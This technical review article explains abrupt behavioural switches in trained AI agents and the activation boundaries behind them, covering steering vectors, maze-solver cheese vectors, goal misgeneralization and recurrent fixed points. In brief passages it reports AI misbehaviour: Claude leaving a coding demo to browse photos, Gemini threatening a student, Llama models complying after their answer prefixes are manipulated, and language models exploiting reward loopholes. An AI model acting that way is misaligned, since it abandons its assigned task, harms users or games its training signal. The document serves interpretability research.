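# Abrupt behavioural switches in trained agents and the low-dimensional activation boundaries behind them

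## What counts as a behavioural switch and as a low-dimensional boundary

A behavioural switch is a change in a trained AI system from one recognisable pattern of behaviour to another, over a period much shorter than the time the system spends in either. These systems are neural networks. Some are reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to play a game or control a machine. Others are language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and can use that text to operate software. Researchers who study the internals of such networks have proposed that many switches occur because the numbers a network computes drift across a boundary, and that only a few features of those numbers determine which side they are on.

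A much-cited case dates from October 2024, when Anthropic announced in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) that its language model Claude could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving a cursor and typing. While staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude "suddenly took a break from our coding demo" and began to look through photographs of Yellowstone National Park, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) opens with this episode and gives other examples. The developers of the language model Phi-4 reported that a single token can make the probability of a correct answer to a maths problem plummet. Google's Gemini abruptly threatened a student who was using it to study. Llama models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse when someone manipulates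 the first few tokens of the answer.

The Yellowstone episode fits the definition because Claude moved quickly from coding to browsing. In another slip from the same recordings, Claude clicked in the wrong place, stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. That doesn't fit the definition, because it was a single wrong action rather than a change of pattern. Anthropic published no measurements of the model's internals during either event, so the Yellowstone case illustrates the phenomenon but doesn't show its cause. Li and colleagues offer a stylised model of the phenomenon, in which the text follows one of two modes that look alike up to some point and hardly overlap a few tokens later. They call a short stretch that settles a feature of the final output a critical window. Their model describes the probabilities of text and makes no assumption about what the network computes internally.

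### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In modern agents this rule is a neural network, a sequence of *layers* that each take in a list of numbers and compute a new list. Training sets the network's *weights*, the constants used in these computations. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its *activations*. The activations at one layer form a vector *h* with *d* entries, which is a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space, where *d* may be a few dozen in a small agent and many thousands in a large language model.

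Most language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running vector called the *residual stream*. The stream at any layer equals the initial encoding of the input plus everything that the layers up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A recurrent network instead has a *hidden state*, a set of activations that it passes from one time step to the next and that serves as its memory.

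A *direction* is a fixed vector *u* of length one in activation space. The *projection* of an activation *h* onto it is the dot product *u*·*h*, which measures how far *h* lies along *u*. All the weighted sums of a few directions form a *subspace*. Much of the research rests on the hope that a concept such as "this request is harmful" corresponds to one direction, so that the projection onto that direction measures the strength of the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they review many counterexamples.

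To find out what an activation encodes, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the situation from the activations. To change behaviour, they use *steering*, which replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where *v* is a chosen vector and α is the steering strength. Often, *v* is the average activation over examples that show a behaviour minus the average over examples that do not. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Steering that reliably changes behaviour is evidence of causal influence, though the added vector may disturb several things at once.

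### Three kinds of abruptness

"Sudden" can refer to a change in time, in the input, or under intervention, and papers on switches do not always keep these apart.

A switch that is abrupt in time happens within one episode or one answer. *How Do You Act?* (2020) tracked the activations of an agent that swings a pole upright and then balances it. While the agent balanced the pole, the activations of a layer repeatedly switched between two distinct paths. A damaged copy of the agent never stabilised the pole, and the two paths never appeared in its activations.

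A switch is abrupt in the input when two nearly identical situations lead to different behaviour. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) tested this on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. It set the cart's starting position and both velocities to zero, varied only the pole's starting angle, over 10,000 values, then ran an agent from each angle and added up its reward. Neighbouring angles gave sharply different totals, although nothing in these runs was random. Making the agent act at random 5% of the time shrank the jumps but did not remove them. Each total covers a whole episode, so a jump between neighbouring angles may reflect a long chain of decisions set off by one early difference.

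Abruptness under intervention means that a small change in steering strength changes the behaviour. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, steered language models towards concepts such as joy or evil, sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The proportion mostly followed an S-shaped curve in α, nearly flat at first, then rising, then flat again. How abrupt such a curve looks depends partly on the knob that the experimenter turns. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) compared two ways of strengthening the same intervention. Raising its scaling factor had almost its full effect at once, like an on/off switch, whereas applying it to more and more layers shifted the model's internal representations smoothly.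 (The comparison measured representations and not behaviour.)

Any of these can occur without the others. If a door slams in front of an agent, its behaviour may change abruptly because its input did, even though its policy responds smoothly to small differences in input. Two episodes that start from nearly identical states may diverge from the first step, while the behaviour within each stays steady. An experimenter can also produce a sharp change that the agent would never show on its own, by pushing activations along a direction in which no natural input moves them.

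In all three cases the activations change while the weights stay fixed. Behaviour can also change suddenly during training, as the weights are updated. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, gradually trained 99 very small networks on a task in which a second, easier cue became useful partway through. In 46 of them, performance jumped more steeply than in any of the control networks, for which the second cue never became useful. These networks had been learning about the cue while a gate close to zero kept it from influencing their answers. *SimHack* (2026) predicts, with a median error of 11.3%, the training step at which at least half of a language model's sampled attempts exploit a loophole in the reward. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found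 jumps during fine-tuning that persisted when they froze the vectors representing the tokens, and traced them to the last step, which turns scores into probabilities. All these jumps occur between versions of a network, before and after an update, whereas a behavioural switch occurs within a single version and has to be explained by what changed in the activations.

### The margin and the boundary

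A network that chooses among actions ends by computing a score for each. The *margin* between two behaviours is the score of the first minus the score of the second. Of the two, the network chooses the first when the margin is positive and the second when it is negative. The *decision boundary* is the set of activations at which the margin is zero. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary similarly for inputs, placing a point on the boundary between two classes if an arbitrarily small change can flip the prediction from one to the other. The same idea applies to a recurrent network's hidden state. *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026) divides the space of hidden states into regions, one for each action, and traces how the state moves through them. In one example, the trajectory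 ends just across a border, in a region where the network emits a different action.

In the phrase "low-dimensional boundary", "low-dimensional" refers to the small number of directions that determine which side of the boundary a point is on. The boundary itself normally has *d* − 1 dimensions in a space of *d* dimensions. For example, the wall between two rooms is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, but one number, a person's distance along the corridor, is enough to determine which room they are in.

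In an invented example, a delivery robot's policy has a layer of 512 activations, and its margin for "carry on delivering" over "go and recharge" depends on only two perpendicular directions in that layer. The projection on the first, *a*, rises as the battery drains, and the projection on the second, *b*, rises as the robot approaches its destination. The margin is 1 + *b* − 2*a*. At each step, *a* grows by 0.10 and *b* by 0.02.

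| Step | *a* | *b* | Margin | Action with the higher score | Chance of "deliver" if the robot samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | deliver | 73% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.28 | deliver | 57% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | deliver | 52% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.52 | −0.08 | recharge | 48% |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.26 | recharge | 44% |

The projections change by the same small amount at every step, including between steps 5 and 6, where the chosen action flips. The boundary is a 511-dimensional surface. Changing the activation along the remaining 510 perpendicular directions doesn't change the robot's choice.

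Strictly, this robot needs only one direction. Its margin is a weighted sum, so the weights −2 and 1 combine the two directions into one, and the projection onto that direction determines whether it recharges. A boundary that bends requires more directions. If the robot recharged only when the battery was low *and* the destination was far away, for example, the boundary would have a corner, and no single projection could separate the two sides.

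Earlier work on image classifiers found a similar pattern in pixel space. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured how the boundary curves near natural images and found it almost flat in the large majority of directions. The few directions in which it did curve were largely the same from image to image, including images not used to find them. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) projected images onto small sets of directions and concluded that the network's decisions depend largely on the directions of strong curvature. Both results concern the relevant property, a few directions shared across many inputs, but neither directly addresses agents or activations in the middle of a network.

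A boundary is *low-dimensional* if, across many situations, projections onto the same few directions are enough to tell which side an activation is on. The directions must be shared across situations because, close to any single point on a smooth boundary, one direction (the perpendicular to the surface) always determines the side, in every network. Finding a low count at one point is therefore not a discovery. Researchers test whether a boundary is low-dimensional by, for example, removing candidate directions and checking whether the agent still makes the same choice.

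A low-dimensional boundary at the last layer may only reflect the number of outputs the agent chooses between. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni write the gap between two tokens' scores as the projection of the final activation onto the difference between the two tokens' vectors, which is one direction by construction. Similarly, if an agent picks among four actions using weighted sums of its last activations, its choice can depend on at most three directions there. Finding a low-dimensional boundary is informative at earlier layers, or for behaviours that involve many different tokens and actions, such as browsing for photographs.

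### What a jump in action can and cannot reveal

The robot's flip did not require an unusual event inside the network. Choosing the highest-scoring action (argmax) depends only on the sign of the margin, not its size, so the action changes all at once even when the margin passes through zero slowly and evenly. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a version of this for the best policy under a given reward. When two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make one of them the unique best choice. Breaking ties with a fair coin does not remove the jump, because the winning action's probability still goes straight from one half to one.

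Random sampling makes the step more gradual. The last column of the table comes from the softmax function, which language models and many agents use to turn scores into probabilities, and it changes only from 52% to 48% where the argmax column flips. The *temperature*, a setting that divides the scores before the conversion, controls how gradual the change is. At temperature 1, raising a behaviour's probability from 10% to 90% takes a change in margin of about 4.4 units. At temperature 0.1 it takes 0.44, and as the temperature approaches zero the change becomes an abrupt step again. Even at temperature 1, each draw yields one whole token, and everything the model writes afterwards has to continue from it.

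In reinforcement learning, the size of the margin is called the *action gap*, the smallest difference in long-run value between any two actions available in a state. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that as the time between decisions shrinks, this gap shrinks at least in proportion, because an action held for only an instant changes the outcome very little. An agent that decides very often therefore stays close to its boundaries, as measured by these values, and a tiny error in its estimates is enough to change its choice.

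Such flips need not amount to a switch, because the next small fluctuation can reverse them. One pattern of behaviour replaces another only if something keeps the margin on its new side. In the robot's case, the continued draining of the battery does this. In other cases, the new action may itself bring the agent into situations that favour repeating it. In both cases, the network's activations can change smoothly throughout, and the abruptness can come entirely from the final choice of action.

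A stronger claim is that the network itself holds the new behaviour in place. Evidence for this has to come from the margin and the activations, since the actions would look the same either way. One possible sign is a *basin*, a region of activation space where later layers or time steps pull points closer together, so that activations on either side of a border move apart instead of drifting across it. Another is *hysteresis*, a dependence on history in which the signal level that triggers a switch differs from the level that reverses it. If the robot went back to its delivery as soon as its battery rose past the level at which it had given up, with everything else unchanged, there would be no hysteresis, and a smooth margin followed by argmax would be enough to explain the switch.

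## Memoryless agents and the maze solver with two goals

The simplest kind of switch occurs when two learned tendencies favour different actions. Suppose an agent at a fork can turn left towards one goal or right towards another, and the score for each turn grows with the strength of the agent's tendency to pursue that goal. The margin is then the difference in strength between the two tendencies, and the agent changes course when the weaker tendency becomes the stronger one.

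Many agents are also memoryless. They have no hidden state, so the current observation alone determines their action probabilities. Such a policy can't show hysteresis, and a switch has to begin with a change in what the agent observes. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a related result, that every local change of action in a deterministic policy lies on a border between regions of situations. This holds however many activation directions the policy's network uses. A memoryless agent can still keep to a new course if a goal attracts it more strongly at close range, since one step towards the goal then makes the next more likely.

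### The maze and the decision square

The best-studied case is a game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a set of networks to play it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed one of these networks. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. At each step it receives a 64×64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in four directions or staying put. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes walks to it and sometimes walks, just as competently, to the top-right corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an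 unintended goal.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest route to any square. The square where the route to the cheese parts from the route to the corner is the *decision square*. Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes, discarded those with no decision square or with cheese in the training region, and kept 5,239 runs. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time using three distances:

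- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these grew. The distance between cheese and corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the forum post in which the team first presented the work, shows the mouse making a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but not a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in another.

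The third distance is an odd predictor, because the behaviour of an agent that simply tried to reach the cheese quickly would depend on the number of steps, not on straight-line distance through walls. A reader of the post warned that coefficients for correlated features can be misleading and can even have the wrong sign. The team found that the three coefficients kept their signs across 2,000 random splits of the data, but in some regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance to the cheese was no longer predictive.

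The regression draws a flat boundary, but in a space of maze measurements rather than activations. It gets roughly one maze in six wrong, partly because the mouse samples its moves at random. It also compares different mazes, so the switch it describes is between mazes rather than within a run. Mini and colleagues do not report runs in which the mouse set out for one goal and then turned to the other. The two goals are also a simplification, since in some mazes the mouse reaches neither and settles well short of the corner.

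### Eleven channels and one edited activation

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid over the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The team inspected the channels by eye and found eleven whose positive values follow the cheese wherever it is placed. To test whether these channels influence the choice, they ran the network on one maze, copied the eleven channels' activations into a run on another maze, and let the later layers finish the computation. The copying changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

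The effect looks tiny when averaged over every square of a maze. In 30 mazes, the action probabilities moved by 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere and 0.88% with it in the same place, compared with 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively, for eleven channels picked at random. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that such an average can't distinguish many trivial changes from a few large ones at the squares that matter.

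They then edited the network by hand, setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to +5.5 at the grid position matching a square of their choice, where cheese would normally produce a value of about 0.6. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the chosen area. The edit worked less well the farther the target was from the route between the bottom-left start and the top-right corner. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, estimated off the cuff in the forum post's comments that editing about eleven activations would succeed roughly 50% of the time for targets in the top left of the largest mazes and 14% for those in the bottom right.

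The paper's own score is harder to interpret because it is a per-step probability. For each target square, the team took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest route, then averaged over all squares. On 13×13 mazes without cheese, the score was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. Over a ten-step route, 0.647 per step gives about a 1.3% chance of reaching the target without a wrong turn or a pause, and 0.695 gives about 2.6%. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so information about the cheese must also reach the decision by paths outside the eleven channels.

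### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team's other method was to subtract a whole vector from the layer's activations. They recorded the activations with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. Subtracting it at every step cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the subtraction was not just damaging the network.

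Adding the cheese vector, however, had no effect on cheese-seeking. The simplest account of the boundary, in which the margin is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, doesn't explain this result. Under that account, adding the vector would raise the margin by exactly as much as subtracting the vector lowers it, and a median of 0.81 left some room for an increase. The later layers must therefore respond unevenly to movement along the vector's direction.

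Peli Grietzer, one of the team, suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would add no new information. Two observations support this. In many mazes, though not all, the mouse behaves after the subtraction just as it does when there is no cheese. And a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese lies within about two squares of its original position. Each cheese position therefore needs its own vector, so no single cheese direction works across situations.

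The *top-right vector* is a better candidate for a shared direction. It is the activations for a maze with an added corridor reaching the extreme top-right corner, minus those for the original maze. Turner found that adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, often even in mazes with quite different walls. In one maze, half the vector had a minor effect, the full vector had a strong one, and twenty times the vector severely disrupted the mouse's choices. Small mazes were usually less affected, and a vector taken from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the corner less attractive, which Turner could not explain. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, as expected if the two pulls are separate and additive.

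It is debatable whether these edits change the pulls at all. A commenter on the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might only encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is would be one way to retarget the motivation. The distinction still matters for the boundary, because an edit to the cheese's encoded location moves the activations relative to the boundary but reveals little about which features the network uses to compare the goals. In other agents, too, an apparent preference between goals has depended on perception. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze to study why such agents seem to choose between objects by colour rather than shape, and traced the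 preference to how the agents learn to detect the goal object.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) provides evidence about the weighing itself. It reports that several channels in the last convolutional layer of the same maze network correspond to directions of movement. When the activations of channel 121 add up to more than 30, the mouse almost always goes up. In mazes like those used in training, the cheese is then nearly always up too. In other mazes it usually isn't, but the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time. Setting this channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful, raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

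The post proposes that many such components each push for a move, that the final layers add up the pushes, and that the mouse goes in the direction with the larger total. This is the simplest form of the two-pull mechanism. The experiment on channel 121 shows that one of the pushes is causal, but the adding-up is still a hypothesis. Zeroing sixteen important channels together in a test maze changed many of the mouse's probabilities, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, so the pushes seem to be spread over many channels.

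### An agent with several targets

The cheese channels suggest that a network might have separate channels for each goal. In 2026, researchers tested this with a smaller convolutional network trained on Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze. The agent must collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The researchers placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and made the agent walk the same steps every time. The same channels responded to all four objects, and the researchers found none devoted to a particular object. The channels' activity rose and fell in near-identical patterns for each object (the average correlation was above 0.93 in both layers examined), but at different overall levels.

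The researchers next built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Without intervention, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8 instead, it went for the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate the maze. Vectors built for particular objects, the same way as the cheese vector, worked much less well.

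Adding a constant to every activation moves the layer along a single direction, the one in which all entries are equal, and the projection onto that direction is proportional to the layer's average activation. The red, blue and green keys therefore lie in order along one line in that layer, with a boundary between each neighbouring pair. This contradicts the idea of one direction per goal but is consistent with a low-dimensional boundary, and if anything the three goals lie on fewer directions than expected.

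The single line may not be a full description, for two reasons. First, a direction can combine many channels, so the targets may have separate directions even though they don't have separate channels. A linear probe, which reads each target from its own weighted sum of activations, identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy from one of the layers. This suggests that separate directions may exist, although the probe cannot show that the network uses them. Second, it matters where in the maze the activations occur. Strongly negative activations mark the parts that the agent has yet to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. When the researchers set the activations in some arms of the cross to zero, the agent avoided those arms in every trial, whichever object they held.

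The average activation also jumps in ordinary play, when the agent picks up the blue key and sets off for the next target. A positive constant may imitate that later stage of the game, which would explain why it sends the agent to the green key. The researchers had no firm explanation for why a negative constant favours the red one. The order is different in an earlier layer, where a constant of +0.30 leads to the red key 75% of the time. The zeroing experiment is better evidence of how the network normally chooses, because zero is within the normal range, while the constants push the network into states it doesn't reach in play. Most of the results come from a single saved version of one network.

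### A balancing agent with units removed

*How Do You Act?* approached the question by damaging the network. Its pole-balancing agent has two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units and no memory. The agent's activations alternate between two paths, one for each direction the cart moves. This back-and-forth is how the agent balances the pole, so it counts as one pattern of behaviour, not a series of switches. A better example of a switch comes earlier in the episode, when the agent stops swinging the pole up and begins to steady it. The activations jump to a new path at about the moment the cart reaches the end of its rail and has to reverse.

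The experimenters were surprised that very similar states could produce very different activations, and suggested that the network's response might depend on when a state occurs. A memoryless network can't respond to timing, so some small difference in the observation, perhaps in the sign of a velocity, must send the activations down one path or the other. The separation may also be smaller than it looks, because the paths appear in a plot made with UMAP, a method that reduces hundreds of dimensions to two by keeping neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve the distances between groups. The plot's two axes are also no evidence that two directions determine the behaviour.

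To damage the agent, the experimenters set blocks of adjacent units to zero for a whole episode. On the task of swinging up the pole and balancing it, removing 20 units from the first layer usually made little difference, but removing units 100–119 or 270–289 made the agent fail. The effects of larger removals depended on the layer and the task:

| Task | Units removed from the first layer | Units removed from the second layer |
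|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart, then balance it | Slow, steady loss of reward | Sharp loss even for small removals |
| Swing up a pendulum with no cart | Slow, steady loss of reward | Little effect up to about a third |
| Balance a pole on a cart, starting upright | Generally no effect up to about half | Sharp loss even for small removals |

The experimenters inferred from this pattern that the first layer handles swinging up and the second handles the cart. Some removals increased the reward, which suggests that units compete. However, these results do not show how many directions the agent depends on. A direction usually runs through many units, so removing 20 units weakens many directions a little without eliminating any of them. An agent that still works after losing half a layer might depend on one direction spread across all the units, or on many directions that duplicate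 each other.

### Locating the boundary

The copying experiment, the edits to channel 55 and the zeroing of channel 121 establish that a few channels in the maze solver causally influence which way the mouse goes. None of these studies mapped the boundary between the two goals. That would have required recording the margin and the activations at many decision squares, finding where the margin passes through zero, and checking whether the same few projections predict its sign in new mazes. Mini and colleagues measured how often an edit changed the preferred action and how much it changed the probabilities, but not how far the activations had to move before the preference flipped.

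Others have located boundary points, though not always in activation space. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) lists such points for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, but describes them by 16 features of the game and by how much each feature contributes to the decision. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) worked in activation space, using small memoryless agents that look for cheese on an open grid. They recorded a layer's activations, *a*, then moved the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse and recorded the new activations, *a′*. They then searched for the smallest *s* at which the step towards the cheese no longer scored highest when they replaced *a* with *a* + *s*(*a′* − *a*). At *s* = 1 the layer holds the activations for the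 mirrored cheese, so *s* measures how far the boundary lies along the line from *a* to *a′*.

Some of these agents had trained with the cheese in the top-left corner in about half of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest, and had learned to reach it wherever it was. In nearly all of them, *s* was larger when the mouse was to the right of the cheese or below it than when it was to the left or above. The average difference was 0.25 in one group of 41 agents and 0.17 in the other 63. From the right or from below, a step towards the cheese is also a step towards the top-left corner. Two pulls that add up, one towards the cheese and one towards the corner, would produce this pattern, because the margin is larger when both favour the same move.

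The agents' training histories complicate that reading. Most of the agents went through a phase of always heading for the corner before they learned to find the cheese. Those that skipped this phase showed more asymmetry at the end of training (0.30 against 0.18), although they should have shown less if the asymmetry were left over from it. Elliott and colleagues leave the cause open. Their method draws a new line for every arrangement of mouse and cheese, so it gives the distance to the boundary in each one but doesn't test whether the same few directions would work in all of them.

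## Recurrent agents and switches between stable states

Unlike a memoryless agent, a recurrent agent can continue a new behaviour after the cause has passed, even if its observations are the same as they were before. A single recurrent unit is enough to show how this happens.

### One unit with two stable states

Suppose an agent's hidden state is one number, *x*, which changes at each step according to

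x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u).

The input *u* comes from the environment, the 2 is the strength of the unit's connection to itself, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps *x* between −1 and 1. The agent explores when *x* is positive and heads home when *x* is negative.

A *fixed point* is a value that the update leaves unchanged. At *u* = 0 there are three, near 0.96, 0 and −0.96. The outer two are stable, because each update shrinks a small deviation from them to about 17% of its size. The middle one is unstable, because each update roughly doubles a small deviation from it. *x* ends up near 0.96 from any positive starting value and near −0.96 from any negative one. The starting points that lead to a stable state form its *basin*, and the border between two basins is a *separating boundary*.

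A network can also settle into a *limit cycle*, a repeating loop of states to which nearby states converge. For example, if the unit's connection to itself is −2 instead of 2, *x* ends up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96.

With the connection back at 2, let *u* slowly fall. The upper stable state moves down and the separating boundary moves up to meet it:

| *u* | Upper stable state | Separating boundary | Lower stable state | Steps for a small disturbance of the upper state to shrink to a tenth |
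|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0 | −0.96 | 1.3 |
| −0.30 | 0.91 | 0.31 | −0.98 | 2.2 |
| −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.59 | −0.99 | 6.8 |
| −0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.99 | 25 |
| −0.55 | none | none | −0.99 | – |

The two meet and vanish when u is just below −0.53, and *x* falls to the lower state. A change like this in the number or stability of a network's stable states is called a *bifurcation*. Near a fixed point, each update multiplies a small disturbance by 2(1 − x²), and the upper state stops being stable when this factor reaches 1, at x = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Putting that value into the fixed-point equation gives the bifurcation point, u ≈ 0.88 − 1.41 = −0.53.

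If *u* now rises back to zero, *x* stays low, and the agent keeps heading home. It starts exploring again only when *u* exceeds about +0.53. This hysteresis disappears if the connection strength is below 1, because the unit then has a single stable state for every *u*.

### Two ways to switch

A disturbance can push the state across a fixed boundary between stable states. This takes a push of 0.96 at *u* = 0 but only 0.22 at *u* = −0.5. The input can also change the dynamics so that the old stable state vanishes, and the state then moves without a push.

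Slowing recovery warns of a switch only when the current stable state is about to vanish. As *u* approaches −0.53, the agent takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, because the factor that shrinks them at each step approaches 1. A sudden large push at *u* = 0 can cause a switch without this warning. Slow recovery also doesn't always mean that a switch is coming. At *u* = 0, a unit with a connection of 0.95 needs about 45 steps to shrink a disturbance to a tenth of its size, yet it never has a second stable state to switch to.

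*x* still moves slowly just after the stable state has vanished. If *u* drops to −0.55 while *x* is at 0.80, *x* takes 19 steps to fall to 0.51 and then only five more to reach −0.88. An observer would see the agent explore steadily for a long time and then turn abruptly for home, about 20 steps after the input changed.

The separating boundary is also different from the decision boundary, which in this agent is always at *x* = 0. The decision boundary determines what the agent does now, while the separating boundary determines where it will settle if the input stays the same. Suppose *u* is −0.5 and a disturbance pushes *x* down to 0.3. The agent is still exploring, but *x* is already in the lower basin. The next two values of *x* are 0.10 and −0.29, so the agent turns for home two steps later with no further change in its input.

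In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) studied a network that uses basins like these as memory. It adds two binary numbers one pair of digits at a time, so it must store whether to carry a 1. Anselmi simplified the weights of a trained two-unit network by hand and proved that the resulting network's hidden states for "carry" and "no carry" stay in two compact regions with a gap between them. Every update lands in the interior of the correct region, so small errors cannot build up, however long the numbers are. The proof shows that a recurrent network can work this way, but it doesn't show that trained agents usually do, because this network is not an agent and learned with a specially designed training objective.

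The low-dimensional claim is that a few projections of the hidden state are enough to tell which basin it is in, even in an agent with hundreds of recurrent units. Researchers often look for such structure by plotting the hidden state along its principal components, the directions in which it varies most. These plots can mislead because a path that looks like a closed loop may not close in the full space, states that are far apart may overlap in the plot, and the direction that determines which of two basins the state is in may be left out if the state normally varies little along it. Changing the hidden state and observing what the agent does provides stronger evidence.

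### A missed reward that removes the old state

The clearest example of a vanishing stable state comes from a model inspired by astrocytes, brain cells that respond more slowly than neurons. *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* joins a fast recurrent network to a slow one. On each trial, the fast network stores a point on a circle and, after a delay, must reach for the matching target. One of four rules determines which target matches. The slow network guesses the rule from its own previous guesses and the rewards that followed them. Each rule applies for 3 to 25 trials before the environment draws another at random. A correct guess earns a reward 90% of the time in the most predictable version of the task and 48% in the least predictable.

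The researchers trained 100 models and then kept their weights fixed. In the most predictable version, the models changed their guess after nearly the same number of unrewarded trials each time. When rewards were less reliable, they persisted longer and the timing varied more. They also tended to go through the four rules in a set order.

To find the cause, the researchers held the slow network's inputs constant and followed its hidden state. With a constant guess and constant reward, the state settled into a limit cycle inside the region for that guess. When they withheld the reward, this cycle disappeared and the state moved towards a new one in the region for a different guess. In the example they show, it took three trials to cross the border. After the crossing, the new guess became part of the input and changed the dynamics again. The borders between regions stayed in place because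 they depend only on how the network turns its hidden state into a guess.

This arrangement lets the model keep track of missed rewards without a separate counter. One missed reward starts the state moving, but if the next trial is rewarded before the state crosses the border, the old dynamics apply again. In the less predictable tasks, the state moved more slowly after a missed reward, so it took more missed rewards to cause a switch.

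The researchers intervened by holding the inputs constant, and the result supports the claim that a missed reward removes the old cycle. They also added random noise to the hidden state, which made the timing of switches more variable. They did not move the state along chosen directions to see which ones matter. Their pictures of the four regions are three-dimensional projections, so it is still unknown how many directions are needed to tell the regions apart.

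An agent can also change rules after bad feedback without any stable states of this kind. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer to sort shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent typically tried one rule and changed to the other after a single rejection. It has no hidden state, but its input includes its last eight moves and whether each was accepted. The rejection therefore stays in the input, and the agent can keep to the new rule by responding to that input.

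### Loops in trained policies

Stable states also appear in agents that nobody designed to have them. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents using three types of recurrent network and two training methods. The agents played video games such as CoinRun and Jumper, and navigated small mazes while seeing only a 3×3 window. Whenever an agent reached the goal of a maze, the researchers returned it to the start of the same maze without resetting its hidden state. After several attempts, the agent settled on a route, and its hidden state settled into a loop that repeated with every attempt.

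The loops close in the full activation space, not only in the plots, with a distance of around 0.00001 between a loop's first and last points. When the experimenters added random noise to the hidden state, the state usually returned to the loop quickly. It took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or fish keep moving and the agent has to keep reacting.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to switching, the experimenters started one network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed every copy the same recorded sequence of observations. The copies settled into many different loops, so the network had several stable states under identical input, as hysteresis requires. But most of these loops produced actions that differed from the recorded ones, which in real play would change the observations and break the loop. Only a few tight clusters of loops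 produced the recorded actions and could sustain themselves.

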